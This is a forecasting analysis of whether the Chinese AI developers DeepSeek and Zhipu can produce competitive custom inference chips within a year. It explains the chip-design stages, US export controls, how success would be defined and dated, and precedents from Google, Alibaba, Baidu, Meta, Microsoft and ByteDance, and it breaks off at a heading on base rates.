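# Can Chinese AI Developers Deliver Competitive Custom Chips Within a Year?

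## The chip projects of DeepSeek and Zhipu, and how an AI chip is made

DeepSeek and Zhipu are Chinese AI model developers that have never shipped a chip. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, started in 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in early 2025 for cheap, capable models that anyone can download. Zhipu, based in Beijing, makes the GLM series of models and uses the name Z.ai abroad. Both run their models on accelerators, which are processors designed for AI calculations. They buy these chips from other companies, mainly Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China.

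In July 2026 journalists reported that DeepSeek was developing a chip and that Zhipu was considering one. Each would be a custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), designed to one firm's specification for a narrow set of tasks. These chips would be for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, rather than for training. Unlike DeepSeek and Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance have had chip programmes for years. Whether either newcomer can have a working, competitive chip within a year depends on how far its project had got by July 2026 and how long the remaining steps take.

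### What the reports establish

Reuters first reported on 7 July 2026 that DeepSeek was developing its own AI chip, in a story The Straits Times carried as *China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chip was for inference, that the work was at an early stage, and that DeepSeek was in talks with chip-design firms, memory makers and foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). Two of them said DeepSeek had hired more chip engineers in recent months, privately and without advertising. Only one said when the project had started, which was about a year before the report.

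That date matters because a project whose engineers started work in mid-2025 could, at an ordinary pace, have a finished design by 2027. But a company still approaching potential partners after a year has probably spent much of that year on study and recruitment. Three sources say the project is at an "early stage", while only one gives the mid-2025 date.

*Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (Chen, 2026) cites two unnamed people on the quiet hiring, who may be the same people Reuters spoke to. *DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA* (Wu, 2026) adds that the team covers chip architecture, verification and software, which the Reuters report does not mention. However, *DeepSeek自研AI推理芯片* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that none of the 33 kinds of job DeepSeek advertised in June was in chip design,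 and concludes that the core design work had barely begun. DeepSeek's next recruitment drive, in September, also included no chip design jobs. All of the roughly 150 new posts were for server software and the computing systems behind AI agents, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. The lack of advertisements is weak evidence, though, because Reuters' sources described hiring by private approach.

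DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and a week later, according to Huxiu's *大模型公司造芯* (2026), it had still neither confirmed nor denied the story.

Zhipu's project is at a much earlier stage. The Information, a subscription news site, reported on the same day that the company was weighing a chip of its own, citing three people with direct knowledge of the plan. Two of them said that Zhipu had recently made preliminary inquiries to some Chinese chip design houses and had not selected one. The sourcing is about as good as Reuters' on DeepSeek, but it describes only preliminary inquiries. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that relayed the report, The Information estimated that the project could take more than two years, because Zhipu would have to build a semiconductor team, design and test the chip, and adapt its software. Neither The Standard nor TrendForce's *China AI Model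 Developers Ramp Up In-house Chips* quotes any confirmation from Zhipu.

Both companies stood to gain from the news. Zhipu's Hong Kong-listed shares closed more than 13 percent higher the next day, according to The Standard. The second Huxiu commentary argues that the story helped Zhipu price a planned share sale in mainland China and strengthened DeepSeek's position with suppliers and recruits. That is one commentator's interpretation, but it is a reason to give less weight to any suggestion in either report that the projects are moving quickly.

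As of early December 2026, no news report has since surfaced that names a design partner or a head of the chip team for either project, or that mentions a tape-out, the moment a finished design goes to the factory. The closest thing to an update came in September, when Reuters' *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* reported that DeepSeek had increased its spending on computing infrastructure, chip development and talent, without giving an amount for chips. Some of the money may also go into work with Huawei. In October, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cited two people as saying that DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips.

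A private company has no duty to announce a tape-out, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to the same Reuters story, DeepSeek has hired a broker to prepare a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Companies that list there have to describe their main research projects in the prospectus, which could provide stronger evidence.

Among the other Chinese model developers, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun are the obvious candidates to follow. TrendForce mentions none of them in its July round-up of such plans. Moonshot has at least one alternative to a chip of its own, since Alibaba's Zhenwu accelerators already support its Kimi K3 model, according to Global Times' *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026).

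### Why they want a chip

Demand is the most immediate motive. Daily use of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), rose as much as 27-fold in the week after its release in June 2026. Semafor's *DeepSeek takes control of its hardware* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, doubled in six months. Computing power has not kept up. In July Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers so it could serve existing ones, according to World Journal's *中國智譜採用國產晶片 建成巨型AI數據中心 自建算力邁大步*.

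US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. *DeepSeek造芯进展曝出！梁文锋3年前或已战略布局* (Chen, 2026) recalls that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said years ago that the company's real difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Chinese developers usually turn to Huawei instead, which makes them dependent on another supplier. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). ifeng's *DeepSeek、智谱曝光自研芯片* (2026) reports that Zhipu uses Huawei chips, other Chinese chips and some from Nvidia, and has had trouble adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

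Cost is another motive for Zhipu, whose revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, about $100 million. Huxiu calculates that the company spent more than that on computing alone. DeepSeek's complaint is more technical, and the earlier Huxiu commentary traces it through several generations of models. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, about a sixth of the chip's computing power was lost to moving data. The company also invented a compact number format but could not use it, because the hardware did not support it and the conversion added 50 to 100 percent to the work. In June 2025 DeepSeek published a list of such bottlenecks, with advice to chip designers, at ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture. A chip built around DeepSeek's own models could remove them.

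The pressure on Zhipu may have eased since then. In August it said it was serving a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips at a cost per token comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia processors, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. As the chips on the market improve, a developer has less reason to spend years making its own.

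### From specification to tape-out

Making a chip begins with a specification. The customer decides which models the chip must run, how fast, in which number formats, with how much memory, and at what price and power consumption. A model developer is well placed for this step, and DeepSeek has already done some of it in public. In August 2025 it released a model that used UE8M0, a number format suited to its own methods, and 15 Chinese chip companies adapted their products to it, according to Huxiu. The risk is that the model changes after the chip's design is fixed. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, has a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it), and no existing chip was designed for it.

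Architects then turn the specification into a plan that sets the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory on the chip, and the paths for data between them. They test the plan in a software simulator before anyone draws a circuit. They also decide which circuit blocks to license. These blocks, often called IP, are components such as memory interfaces that another company has already designed and proven. Few firms would design every block themselves, especially for a first chip.

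Next, engineers write the circuit description in a language such as Verilog. It looks like computer code, but it describes circuits that all operate at once, and it specifies what every part of the chip does at each tick of the clock.

Engineers verify the design while it is being written, and verification usually takes more people than the writing. They simulate the circuits under millions of conditions and compare the results with the specification. They also load the design onto emulators, large machines that imitate the unfinished chip slowly but well enough to run real software. They test this much because a fault in the manufactured chip may delay the project by half a year, whereas a programmer can fix faulty software in an afternoon.

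In physical layout, engineers use design software (electronic design automation, or EDA) to translate the description into billions of transistors, place them, and route the wiring so that signals arrive on time and no region overheats. Each foundry has its own design rules for each process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named by a nominal size such as 7 nm (smaller nodes are denser and more efficient). Engineers therefore cannot begin serious layout work until the customer has chosen a foundry and a node. DeepSeek's talks with foundries in July 2026 suggest that it had not yet reached this stage, although companies also discuss capacity with a foundry they have already chosen.

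A company without a large chip team can hand much of the work to a design-service company, which turns a customer's specification into a design a factory can make. OpenAI did this with Broadcom for Jalapeño, the inference chip it unveiled in June 2026. Zhipu's inquiries to design-service companies suggest it may do the same.

The design is final at tape-out. The foundry then makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit. Masks for an advanced node cost millions of dollars. Together with design, licences and testing, they make up a one-off development cost that is the same whether the company makes a thousand chips or a million.

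### From tape-out to the data centre

Wafer fabrication prints the circuits, layer by layer, on silicon discs 30 centimetres across. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps, so the first wafers take about three months, even for urgent orders. The yield is the share of chips on each wafer that work. It tends to be low for a new design or an immature process and to rise with practice.

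The next step is packaging, in which workers cut the wafer into individual chips and mount each one on a base that connects it to the rest of the system. In most large accelerators, the package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Inference needs this memory because the processor has to read a large part of the model's stored numbers again for every token, and it sits idle while it waits for them. The memory and the processor come from different companies, so a developer with working processors may still lack the memory to finish its accelerators.

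When the first packaged chips come back, engineers power them up, look for faults, and try to run the developer's own model. Chips that run it are working samples. Engineers can work around many faults in software. The others require a respin, a second tape-out to correct the design, followed by another wait at the factory.

Software has to be ready by then, so work on it starts during the architecture stage. The chip needs a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for that hardware, along with fast routines for the most common calculations and a system that spreads the work over many chips. Both developers have strengths here. DeepSeek writes its own low-level routines, and Zhipu bought XCore Sigma, a Chinese compiler company, in the summer of 2026, according to World Journal. Zhipu has also adapted its models to nine kinds of Chinese chip. But according to the second Huxiu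 commentary, that work involves finding what different chips have in common, while designing a custom chip requires a different skill, specialising it.

In deployment, the customer orders thousands of chips, builds them into servers with networking and cooling, and moves users onto those servers. Faults that did not appear in a few dozen samples can emerge at this stage.

The durations below are rules of thumb for a large chip on an advanced node. Real projects can be much shorter or longer.

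| Stage | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | 3–6 months |
| Circuit description and verification | 9–15 months |
| Physical layout | 6–9 months, partly alongside verification |
| Masks and wafer fabrication | 3–4 months |
| Packaging with memory | 1–2 months |
| Testing of the first samples | 1–3 months |
| Respin, if needed | 4–8 months |
| Volume production and deployment | 6–12 months |

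Allowing for overlaps, these stages take about one and a half to two and a half years from specification to working samples, and filling a data centre takes longer. Press estimates are similar. Wu puts the path from architecture to mass production at "well over a year", and The Information put Zhipu's timeline at more than two years. Money and talent can shorten the design stages but help much less with the factory stages, so a developer that wants working samples by 7 July 2027, a year after the reports, would have to tape out by about February 2027.

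### The Entity List

American export rules affect almost every one of these stages, and they treat the two companies differently. Suppliers need a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by these rules to any organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The rules also cover some products that foreign companies make with American technology. For most Chinese AI and chip firms on the list, the department refuses licences by default. A listed company may still buy Chinese products that the rules don't cover, and it may sell its own services abroad.

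The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. Many of the companies Zhipu might turn to are also on it. Huawei and the chipmaker Hygon have been on it since 2019 and Moore Threads since 2023, according to Exame's *O misterioso modelo de IA da China que roda em chips chineses* (2026). The department added SMIC, China's leading foundry, in 2020, the chip designer Cambricon in 2022 and its rival Biren in 2023.

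DeepSeek was not on the list as of 19 October 2026, though the evidence is thin. It comes from a passage in Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a commentary on a Department of Homeland Security order made public that day. The order requires civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems but does not restrict commercial dealings with the company. DeepSeek can therefore still approach foreign suppliers of design software and circuit blocks without the licence that Zhipu would need. Washington could end this advantage at any time with a notice in the Federal Register. The advantage is much smaller in manufacturing, because US restrictions on advanced foreign foundries and high-bandwidth memory apply to Chinese chip designers whether or not they are on the list.

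## What would count as success, and by what date

People who ask whether DeepSeek or Zhipu can have its own chip within a year may mean different things. Sending a design to a factory is an achievement, but users gain nothing from it until thousands of chips are running in data centres, which may take another year or two. A forecast is easier to score on four separate outcomes, listed here from easiest to hardest.

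| Outcome | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Tape-out | The developer, or a company working for it, has sent the finished design of a full accelerator to a foundry |
| Working samples | Packaged chips have come back and run one of the developer's own models |
| Volume delivery | The developer has at least 10,000 of the chips installed and serving users |
| Competitive volume delivery | Those chips serve the developer's model at a cost per token no higher than that of the best accelerator it can buy in quantity at that date |

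Each outcome in the table requires all the ones above it, so a forecaster's probabilities should never increase down the table. Proof of working samples also proves tape-out, even if the company never announced it.

The threshold of 10,000 chips is a judgement, since the industry has no standard one. It is about a tenth of the number of Chinese-made chips that Zhipu said it was using in August 2026, and about 6 percent of the number DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia. This is high enough to exclude a pilot project but low enough for a successful first chip to reach.

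### When the year starts

Whether a developer can deliver a chip within a year depends on whether the year starts at the first inquiry, the choice of a design partner or tape-out. Zhipu had only made first inquiries by July 2026. A company at that stage spends much of the next year choosing a partner, hiring engineers and writing a specification, so even a tape-out within the year would be remarkable.

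Once a company has chosen a partner and agreed a specification, the schedule depends mainly on how fast engineers can work. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes that no comparable chip has been faster. At that pace, a developer could tape out within the year but would probably still be waiting for its first chips when the year ended.

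A year is normally long enough to get from tape-out to working samples, but often not to volume delivery. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip taped out in November 2025. They expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of that year.

Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu has named a partner, so fixed calendar dates are safer than a count of months. The first deadline is 7 July 2027, a year after the news reports. The second is 6 December 2027, a year after early December 2026. To have working samples in time, a developer would need to tape out by about February 2027 for the first deadline or about July 2027 for the second.

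The tape-out must happen by the deadline, but the evidence can appear up to six months later, because a prospectus or technical paper may reveal the date only afterward. If no good evidence has appeared by then, the answer is no. The chance of a yes is therefore a little lower than the chance that a tape-out happens in time.

### What would prove each outcome

A clear statement from the company, a listing prospectus, or a filing by the design-service company is enough to confirm tape-out. Failing those, a report from a reliable news organisation should count if at least two people with direct knowledge say the design has gone to the foundry. Reuters' July story about DeepSeek would not count, because its sources described only hiring and talks with suppliers. Patents, job advertisements and a jump in the share price are even weaker evidence.

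A chip should count as a working sample only if there is evidence that it runs a model. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement would meet this test, because OpenAI named the model (GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark) and said samples were running it in the lab at the clock speed and power planned for production. Stronger evidence came in August, when Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the chip scored about as well as Nvidia's on a standard set of maths problems, although OpenAI supplied all the performance figures.

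A photograph is much weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) included a photograph of Broadcom's chief executive handing a wafer to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A wafer is a sign that a foundry has made something, but not that it works. OpenAI's engineers also ran the video game Doom on Jalapeño as a joke. A similar demonstration would not count either, because the chip has to run a language model.

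Independent laboratories sometimes do teardowns, opening a chip's package and examining its circuits. They can often identify the foundry and process node and tell whether the design is new, but they can't tell which models the chip can run. A technical paper based on measurements of real chips is good evidence, but one based only on simulations is poor evidence. Outside commentary may add little to either. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, for instance, discusses design decisions that OpenAI itself disclosed at Hot Chips, an industry conference.

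Evidence of volume delivery must include the number of chips already in service. That number could come from a company statement, a prospectus or a well-sourced press report. Orders and production targets are only plans, and "mass production has begun" could mean a few hundred chips. The evidence must also make clear whose chips they are. Zhipu said in August that it was serving a model entirely on Chinese-made chips, but that did not mean any of them were its own. The Chinese news outlet LatePost reported that they might come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, according to Global Times, and Zhipu would not confirm the suppliers.

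The competitive outcome is the hardest to prove, because it depends on costs that companies rarely publish. The calculation itself is simple:

cost per token = hourly cost of owning and running the chip ÷ tokens served per hour

The hourly cost includes the price of the chip and its share of the server, spread over their working life, plus electricity and cooling. It excludes the one-off development cost, which would make the result depend heavily on how many chips the company made. For example, a development cost of $200 million would add $20,000 per chip if the company made 10,000 chips, but only $2,000 if it made 100,000. Because it excludes development, the hourly cost doesn't measure whether the project was worth the money.

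The custom chip and its rival must run the same model on similar requests. The rival must be one the developer can buy in quantity, so an Nvidia chip that export controls keep out of China does not count. It must also be the best available at the deadline, since Huawei may by then be selling something better than it sells now.

DeepSeek has already published the kind of data that would help judge a chip of its own. In December 2026 it reported that each of its Huawei Ascend 950DT cards brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. If a DeepSeek chip brought in 59 yuan an hour from the same mix of requests at the same prices, it would be doing half the work. It would then be as cost-effective as the Ascend if it cost half as much per hour to own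 and run.

A chip's energy efficiency doesn't show whether it is competitive on cost. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's new Rubin system, but almost the same number per dollar. If neither the developer nor an outside analyst publishes a credible cost comparison, the fourth outcome counts as a "no".

### Hard cases

A chip counts even if a design-service company does nearly all the work, provided that the company makes it for the developer and to the developer's specification. Few companies do everything themselves. OpenAI designed Jalapeño's architecture but relied on Broadcom to implement the chip, and Celestica helped with the circuit boards and server racks. A stricter rule would exclude Zhipu's most likely route.

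A supplier's existing chip with small changes to its memory, packaging, built-in software or branding does not count. A useful test is whether the supplier sells other customers a chip with essentially the same processor. If a developer buys a start-up whose chip is already finished, that chip does not count either, because the developer did not commission it.

Helping to shape another company's chip does not count either. This rule could matter before the first deadline, because Huawei is using DeepSeek's suggestions in a chip due in early 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site udn. Huawei will own that design, and DeepSeek will be one of its customers.

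A test chip that never ships can count for the first two outcomes, tape-out and working samples, but only if it is a complete accelerator. The small trial chips that companies often make to check that a few circuit blocks work on a particular process do not count. If a full design comes back from the factory and runs the developer's model, the developer has achieved both outcomes, even if it then abandons the chip. Deliveries of an improved version would count towards the 10,000. OpenAI, for example, already had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory by August 2026.

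The last case is a slow but cheap chip made on an older process node. It can count for all four outcomes, including the competitive one, because the test is cost per token, not speed. Such a chip is a realistic possibility in China, where custom chips can be cheaper to make on the available processes than general-purpose GPUs, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* points out. The comparison should use the work the chips do. A slow chip might be good value for processing documents overnight but useless for live chat. If DeepSeek used it only for documents, it would have to match the Ascend's cost per token on that work.

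### Which companies to count

Forecasts should treat DeepSeek separately from China's large internet companies, although news reports often group them together. Semafor's *DeepSeek’s AI chip plans* (2026), for example, lists "Alibaba, Baidu, and now DeepSeek" as challengers to Huawei. Alibaba and Baidu were already gaining market share with their own chips when Reuters published its story. If a forecast asked whether "Chinese AI developers" could reach tape-out and produce working samples, the answer would therefore have been yes on the day it was asked, and almost certainly yes for volume delivery too.

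ByteDance was also well ahead of DeepSeek. In February, *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) reported that ByteDance expected sample chips by the end of March and planned to make at least 100,000 chips during the year. Those were only plans, but DeepSeek was still approaching possible partners five months later.

The forecasts should therefore cover only model developers that had not shipped a chip by July 2026. DeepSeek and Zhipu need separate forecasts because their projects are at different stages. A third forecast can estimate the chance that at least one such company succeeds, which would include Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun if any of them turned out to have a secret project. That chance must be at least as high as either of the other two.

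### Why the published estimates seem to disagree

Published estimates of how long a chip takes range from nine months to three years. The Information's figure for Zhipu is more than two years. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said in Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* that a company just starting to design a chip "won't see silicon for three years". HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years for a high-performance chip on a leading process. These figures have different start and end points, as do the two for Jalapeño. The last column of the table shows the date each would give if counted from July 2026.

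| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, on Zhipu | Before the company has a team | Chip tested and software adapted | Over 2 years | After July 2028 |
| Rasgon, on any new chip | Start of design | "Silicon" | 3 years | July 2029 |
| HotHardware, on a typical advanced chip | Concept | Tape-out | 2–3 years | July 2028 to July 2029 |
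| Shan and colleagues, on Jalapeño | First hiring | Tape-out | About 16 months | November 2027 |
| OpenAI, on Jalapeño | Initial design | Tape-out | 9 months | April 2027 |

Whether Jalapeño fits Rasgon's estimate depends on what "silicon" means. If it means the first samples, Jalapeño was much faster, because OpenAI began hiring in mid-2024 and had samples running a model two years later. If it means chips in useful quantities, Jalapeño fits the estimate quite well, since production will only build up during 2027. The same project can therefore be used to claim that a chip takes nine months or that it takes three years.

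The Information's estimate of "more than two years" for Zhipu is just as ambiguous. If that period ends with tested samples, tape-out would probably come in early 2028 and miss both deadlines. If it ends with chips serving customers, tape-out might come about a year before they enter service, in the second half of 2027. Forecasters who accept the estimate could therefore still disagree about whether tape-out will happen by 6 December 2027.

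It is unclear when DeepSeek began serious design work. If it began in mid-2025, HotHardware's estimate of two to three years puts tape-out between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so DeepSeek could meet the second deadline. If it began only in July 2026, the same estimate rules out both deadlines.

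## How long earlier attempts took

The best guide to DeepSeek's and Zhipu's chances is how other companies fared with their first AI chip when chips were not their main business. For eight such projects, there is enough public evidence to date a data-centre chip at least roughly. Amazon is not among them because it bought Annapurna Labs, an experienced chip company, before designing any AI chips.

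In the table, each project's start date is that of the earliest evidence of a dedicated team or design work. The dates for working samples are the latest possible, since a company may have chips running for months before outsiders hear of them.

| First AI chip | Start | Tape-out | Samples working by | In regular use | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | 2015, 15 months after the start | Success, with many later versions |
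| Alibaba Hanguang 800 | Early 2018 | About 10 months into the design | September 2019 | September 2019 | Used only in Alibaba's own cloud; number unknown |
| Baidu Kunlun | July 2018 or earlier | Second half of 2019 | December 2019 | Over 20,000 by August 2021 | Success, with later versions |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 2019 | Unknown | April 2023 | Early 2024, according to Microsoft | Apparently little used |
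| ByteDance accelerator | 2019 or 2022 | 2026 | Unknown | None known | Performance below expectations |
| Meta's first inference chip | 2020 | Unknown | 2022 | Never widely | Roll-out cancelled; successor in use by 2024 |
| Tencent Zixiao | 2020 | By November 2021 | November 2021 | 2023 | In use; number unknown |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Mid-2024 | November 2025 | June 2026 | Not yet | Volume expected during 2027 |

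### The fast projects

Google was the quickest. Its engineers had discussed custom chips since 2006 but started a project only in 2013, after calculating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require the company to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that the team designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. If the factory stages and testing took about five months, the design probably went to the factory within the first year.

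The team saved time by keeping the chip simple. It plugged into existing servers like a graphics card, and the server sent it instructions so it did not have to fetch its own. It used ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, and a mature 28 nm process. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the memory from an Nvidia card of the same period would have roughly tripled the chip's speed, but even without it, the chip ran Google's models 15 to 30 times as fast as competing processors and graphics cards.

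Alibaba took a similar route with the Hanguang 800. Its engineers started development in early 2018, according to *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2020), which covers their presentation of the chip. Alibaba said at the launch that the team had spent seven months on the circuit description and another three getting to tape-out. When Alibaba Cloud (2019) announced the chip that September, the company was already using it for product search, translation and advertising. Sorting the billion product photos that merchants upload each day now took five minutes instead of an hour.

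Alibaba started with more than DeepSeek has. In 2018 it formed T-Head by merging C-Sky, a chip company it had bought, with chip researchers from its own laboratory. The new unit had nearly 300 people, including, according to the earlier Huxiu commentary, architects, circuit designers and verification engineers from the first day. Some of them were working on the Hanguang 800 before T-Head formally existed.

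The chip's later history is less encouraging, because it shows that an AI developer can work to a fast schedule and still end up with a chip suited to older models. Its designers gave it 192 megabytes of memory on the chip and no external memory, which suited the image-recognition models of 2018. At the 2020 conference, someone asked about BERT, a language model. According to Cutress's record of the answer, the chip could run BERT accurately, but the model was too big for one chip and the performance was unsatisfactory. Language models soon became the main work of AI data centres. Peddie notes in *Alibaba’s Hanguang 800* that Alibaba used the chip only in its own cloud and never sold it.

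T-Head's next AI chip, the Zhenwu, took longer, even though the team now had experience. According to a machine-generated timeline published with Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia's China Offerings* (2026), work started in 2020 and testing finished in early 2023. The Huxiu commentary also dates the chip to 2023. The Zhenwu was more ambitious, a general-purpose processor for both training and inference. According to TrendForce (2026), T-Head had delivered 470,000 AI processors by February 2026, over 60 percent of them to outside customers, and 560,000 by the launch of a later model, the M890.

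T-Head needed nearly eight years to get from founding to volume shipments, as Huxiu's commentator says. That period covers three products, so it is not the time needed for one chip. Alibaba was using the first product within about 20 months.

Baidu is the only company of the eight to have published a figure above 10,000 units for its first chip. It announced the chip, Kunlun, in July 2018. Its engineers already had an architecture, because they had been building AI accelerators since 2011 from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. In December 2019 Samsung, which made Kunlun on a 14 nm process, announced that development was complete and that mass production would begin in early 2020. Baidu had more than 20,000 in use by August 2021, at most 37 months after announcing the chip. The chip business is now a subsidiary, Kunlunxin, which filed confidentially for a Hong Kong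 listing in January 2026, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO*.

Tencent set up a chip laboratory, Penglai, in 2020. In November 2021 it unveiled Zixiao, an inference chip, and said the first samples worked. The chip entered regular use in 2023, producing live subtitles for Tencent's video-meeting service. Tencent has not published the total development time, and it still relies on other suppliers. It expects Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

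### Meta and Microsoft

Meta designed an inference chip in 2020 for the models that choose what users see on Facebook and Instagram, and TSMC made it on a 7 nm process. Reuters reported in 2023 that the chip had disappointed in a small test deployment, and that executives had cancelled the wider roll-out in 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Meta publicly described the chip, called MTIA, in May 2023 and presented it largely as a learning exercise. A second version was serving users by April 2024, about four years after Meta started on the first.

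Microsoft was slower. The Information reported in April 2023 that Microsoft had been developing an AI chip since 2019 and that a small group of staff was testing it. Microsoft unveiled the chip as Maia 100 that November and said it would start installing it in early 2024. By then ChatGPT had changed what Microsoft needed from a chip, and The Information reported in 2025 that Maia 100 was not powering any of Microsoft's AI services. Its successor, Maia 200, arrived in January 2026 after delays.

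Both companies had access to TSMC and could pay for the best design partners, so money was not the obstacle. Working samples are therefore a poor predictor of volume delivery, since a customer with an acceptable alternative can buy that instead. DeepSeek would face the same choice if its first chip turned out worse than Huawei's.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the closest precedent for DeepSeek. It set out to make its own inference chip under American export controls, and reporters have followed the project for years.

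Reports differ on when ByteDance's chip effort began. Reuters dates it to at least 2022, when the company began hiring chip staff in earnest. TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026) cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which says ByteDance started building its AI chip team in 2019, aiming for an accelerator modelled on Google's TPU. Both may be right if a small team formed in 2019 and grew in 2022.

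In June 2024, Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on an advanced AI processor, which TSMC was to make. In September, The Information reported that ByteDance hoped to reach mass production by 2026.

In February 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was aiming for samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips within the year. Business Standard's version of the story, *China's ByteDance to launch AI chip, negotiating production with Samsung* (2026), gives the project's code name as SeedChip and cites one source who spoke of gradually raising production to as many as 350,000. ByteDance was now negotiating with Samsung to make the chips, and the talks also covered memory chips, which were extremely scarce.

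That schedule was odd because a company that expects samples in seven weeks must already have sent its design to a factory, yet ByteDance was still negotiating with one. It may have booked a small first run and been negotiating only the larger order. But Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs*, published after the March date had passed, still described the tape-out as expected later in the year.

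A ByteDance spokesperson told Reuters that the information about the chip project was inaccurate, but didn't say which part. Given LatePost's later reporting, the denial is weak evidence that the project didn't exist, though the reported dates, quantities or foundry could still be wrong.

The best evidence about the outcome is TechNode's summary of a LatePost report, from 13 November 2026. According to the summary, the chip reached tape-out that year but performed below expectations, and the team was developing a successor. Shi Yunfeng, who led the AI chip team, had submitted his resignation. The summary does not call the chip SeedChip, but no other ByteDance accelerator was reported to be near tape-out in 2026.

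By the definitions used here, ByteDance had therefore probably achieved a tape-out by December 2026. It probably had working samples too, since running a chip is the simplest way to find out that it is disappointing, although engineers can also learn this from simulations. There is no evidence of volume delivery. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has never publicly disclosed its progress on chips, so it could in theory have installed thousands in secret, but companies rarely order 100,000 units of a chip they are already replacing.

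ByteDance still plans to spend more on its own AI chips in 2027, according to two people cited in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Chen reports that it has also been using an early version of its own CPU, a general-purpose server processor, since late 2025. ByteDance can therefore get its own chip into its data centres, but it has not yet done so with an AI accelerator.

The gap between the February targets and the November result is the most useful part of this history for forecasters. A story based on people with direct knowledge, published seven weeks before the deadline, was wrong about the year's production and probably wrong about the samples. Any similar report about DeepSeek in 2027 deserves the same skepticism.

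### Phone chips and a lost foundry

Two Chinese phone makers' chip projects provide a check on these times. A phone's main processor is about as hard to design as an AI accelerator, though it does not need high-bandwidth memory.

OPPO founded a chip subsidiary, Zeku, in 2019. In December 2021, OPPO unveiled Zeku's first product, a small chip for processing photographs. The team then worked on a main processor for phones and grew to about 3,000 people, but OPPO abruptly closed the company in May 2023, blaming the economy and the weak phone market. After nearly four years, Zeku had not shipped a main processor.

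Xiaomi released one phone processor of its own in 2017 and restarted the project in 2021. A Beijing official announced in October 2024 that the new design had taped out, and Xiaomi began selling phones with the chip, the XRING O1, in May 2025. By then Xiaomi had spent about four years and 13.5 billion yuan on the project, which had more than 2,500 staff. TSMC made the chip on a 3 nm process. Export controls did not prevent this because the chip was for phones.

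Biren's history shows that a chip can work and still fail to reach customers, so working samples alone are a poor measure of success. The Shanghai start-up was founded in 2019 to make AI processors, and its first large chip, the BR100, was running in March 2022, about two and a half years later. In October 2022 the United States restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to China, and TSMC stopped production for Biren while it worked out whether the rules applied. Biren fell back on less powerful versions. It survived and, according to Caixin Global, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but its 2024 revenue was only about 337 million yuan.

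### The base rate

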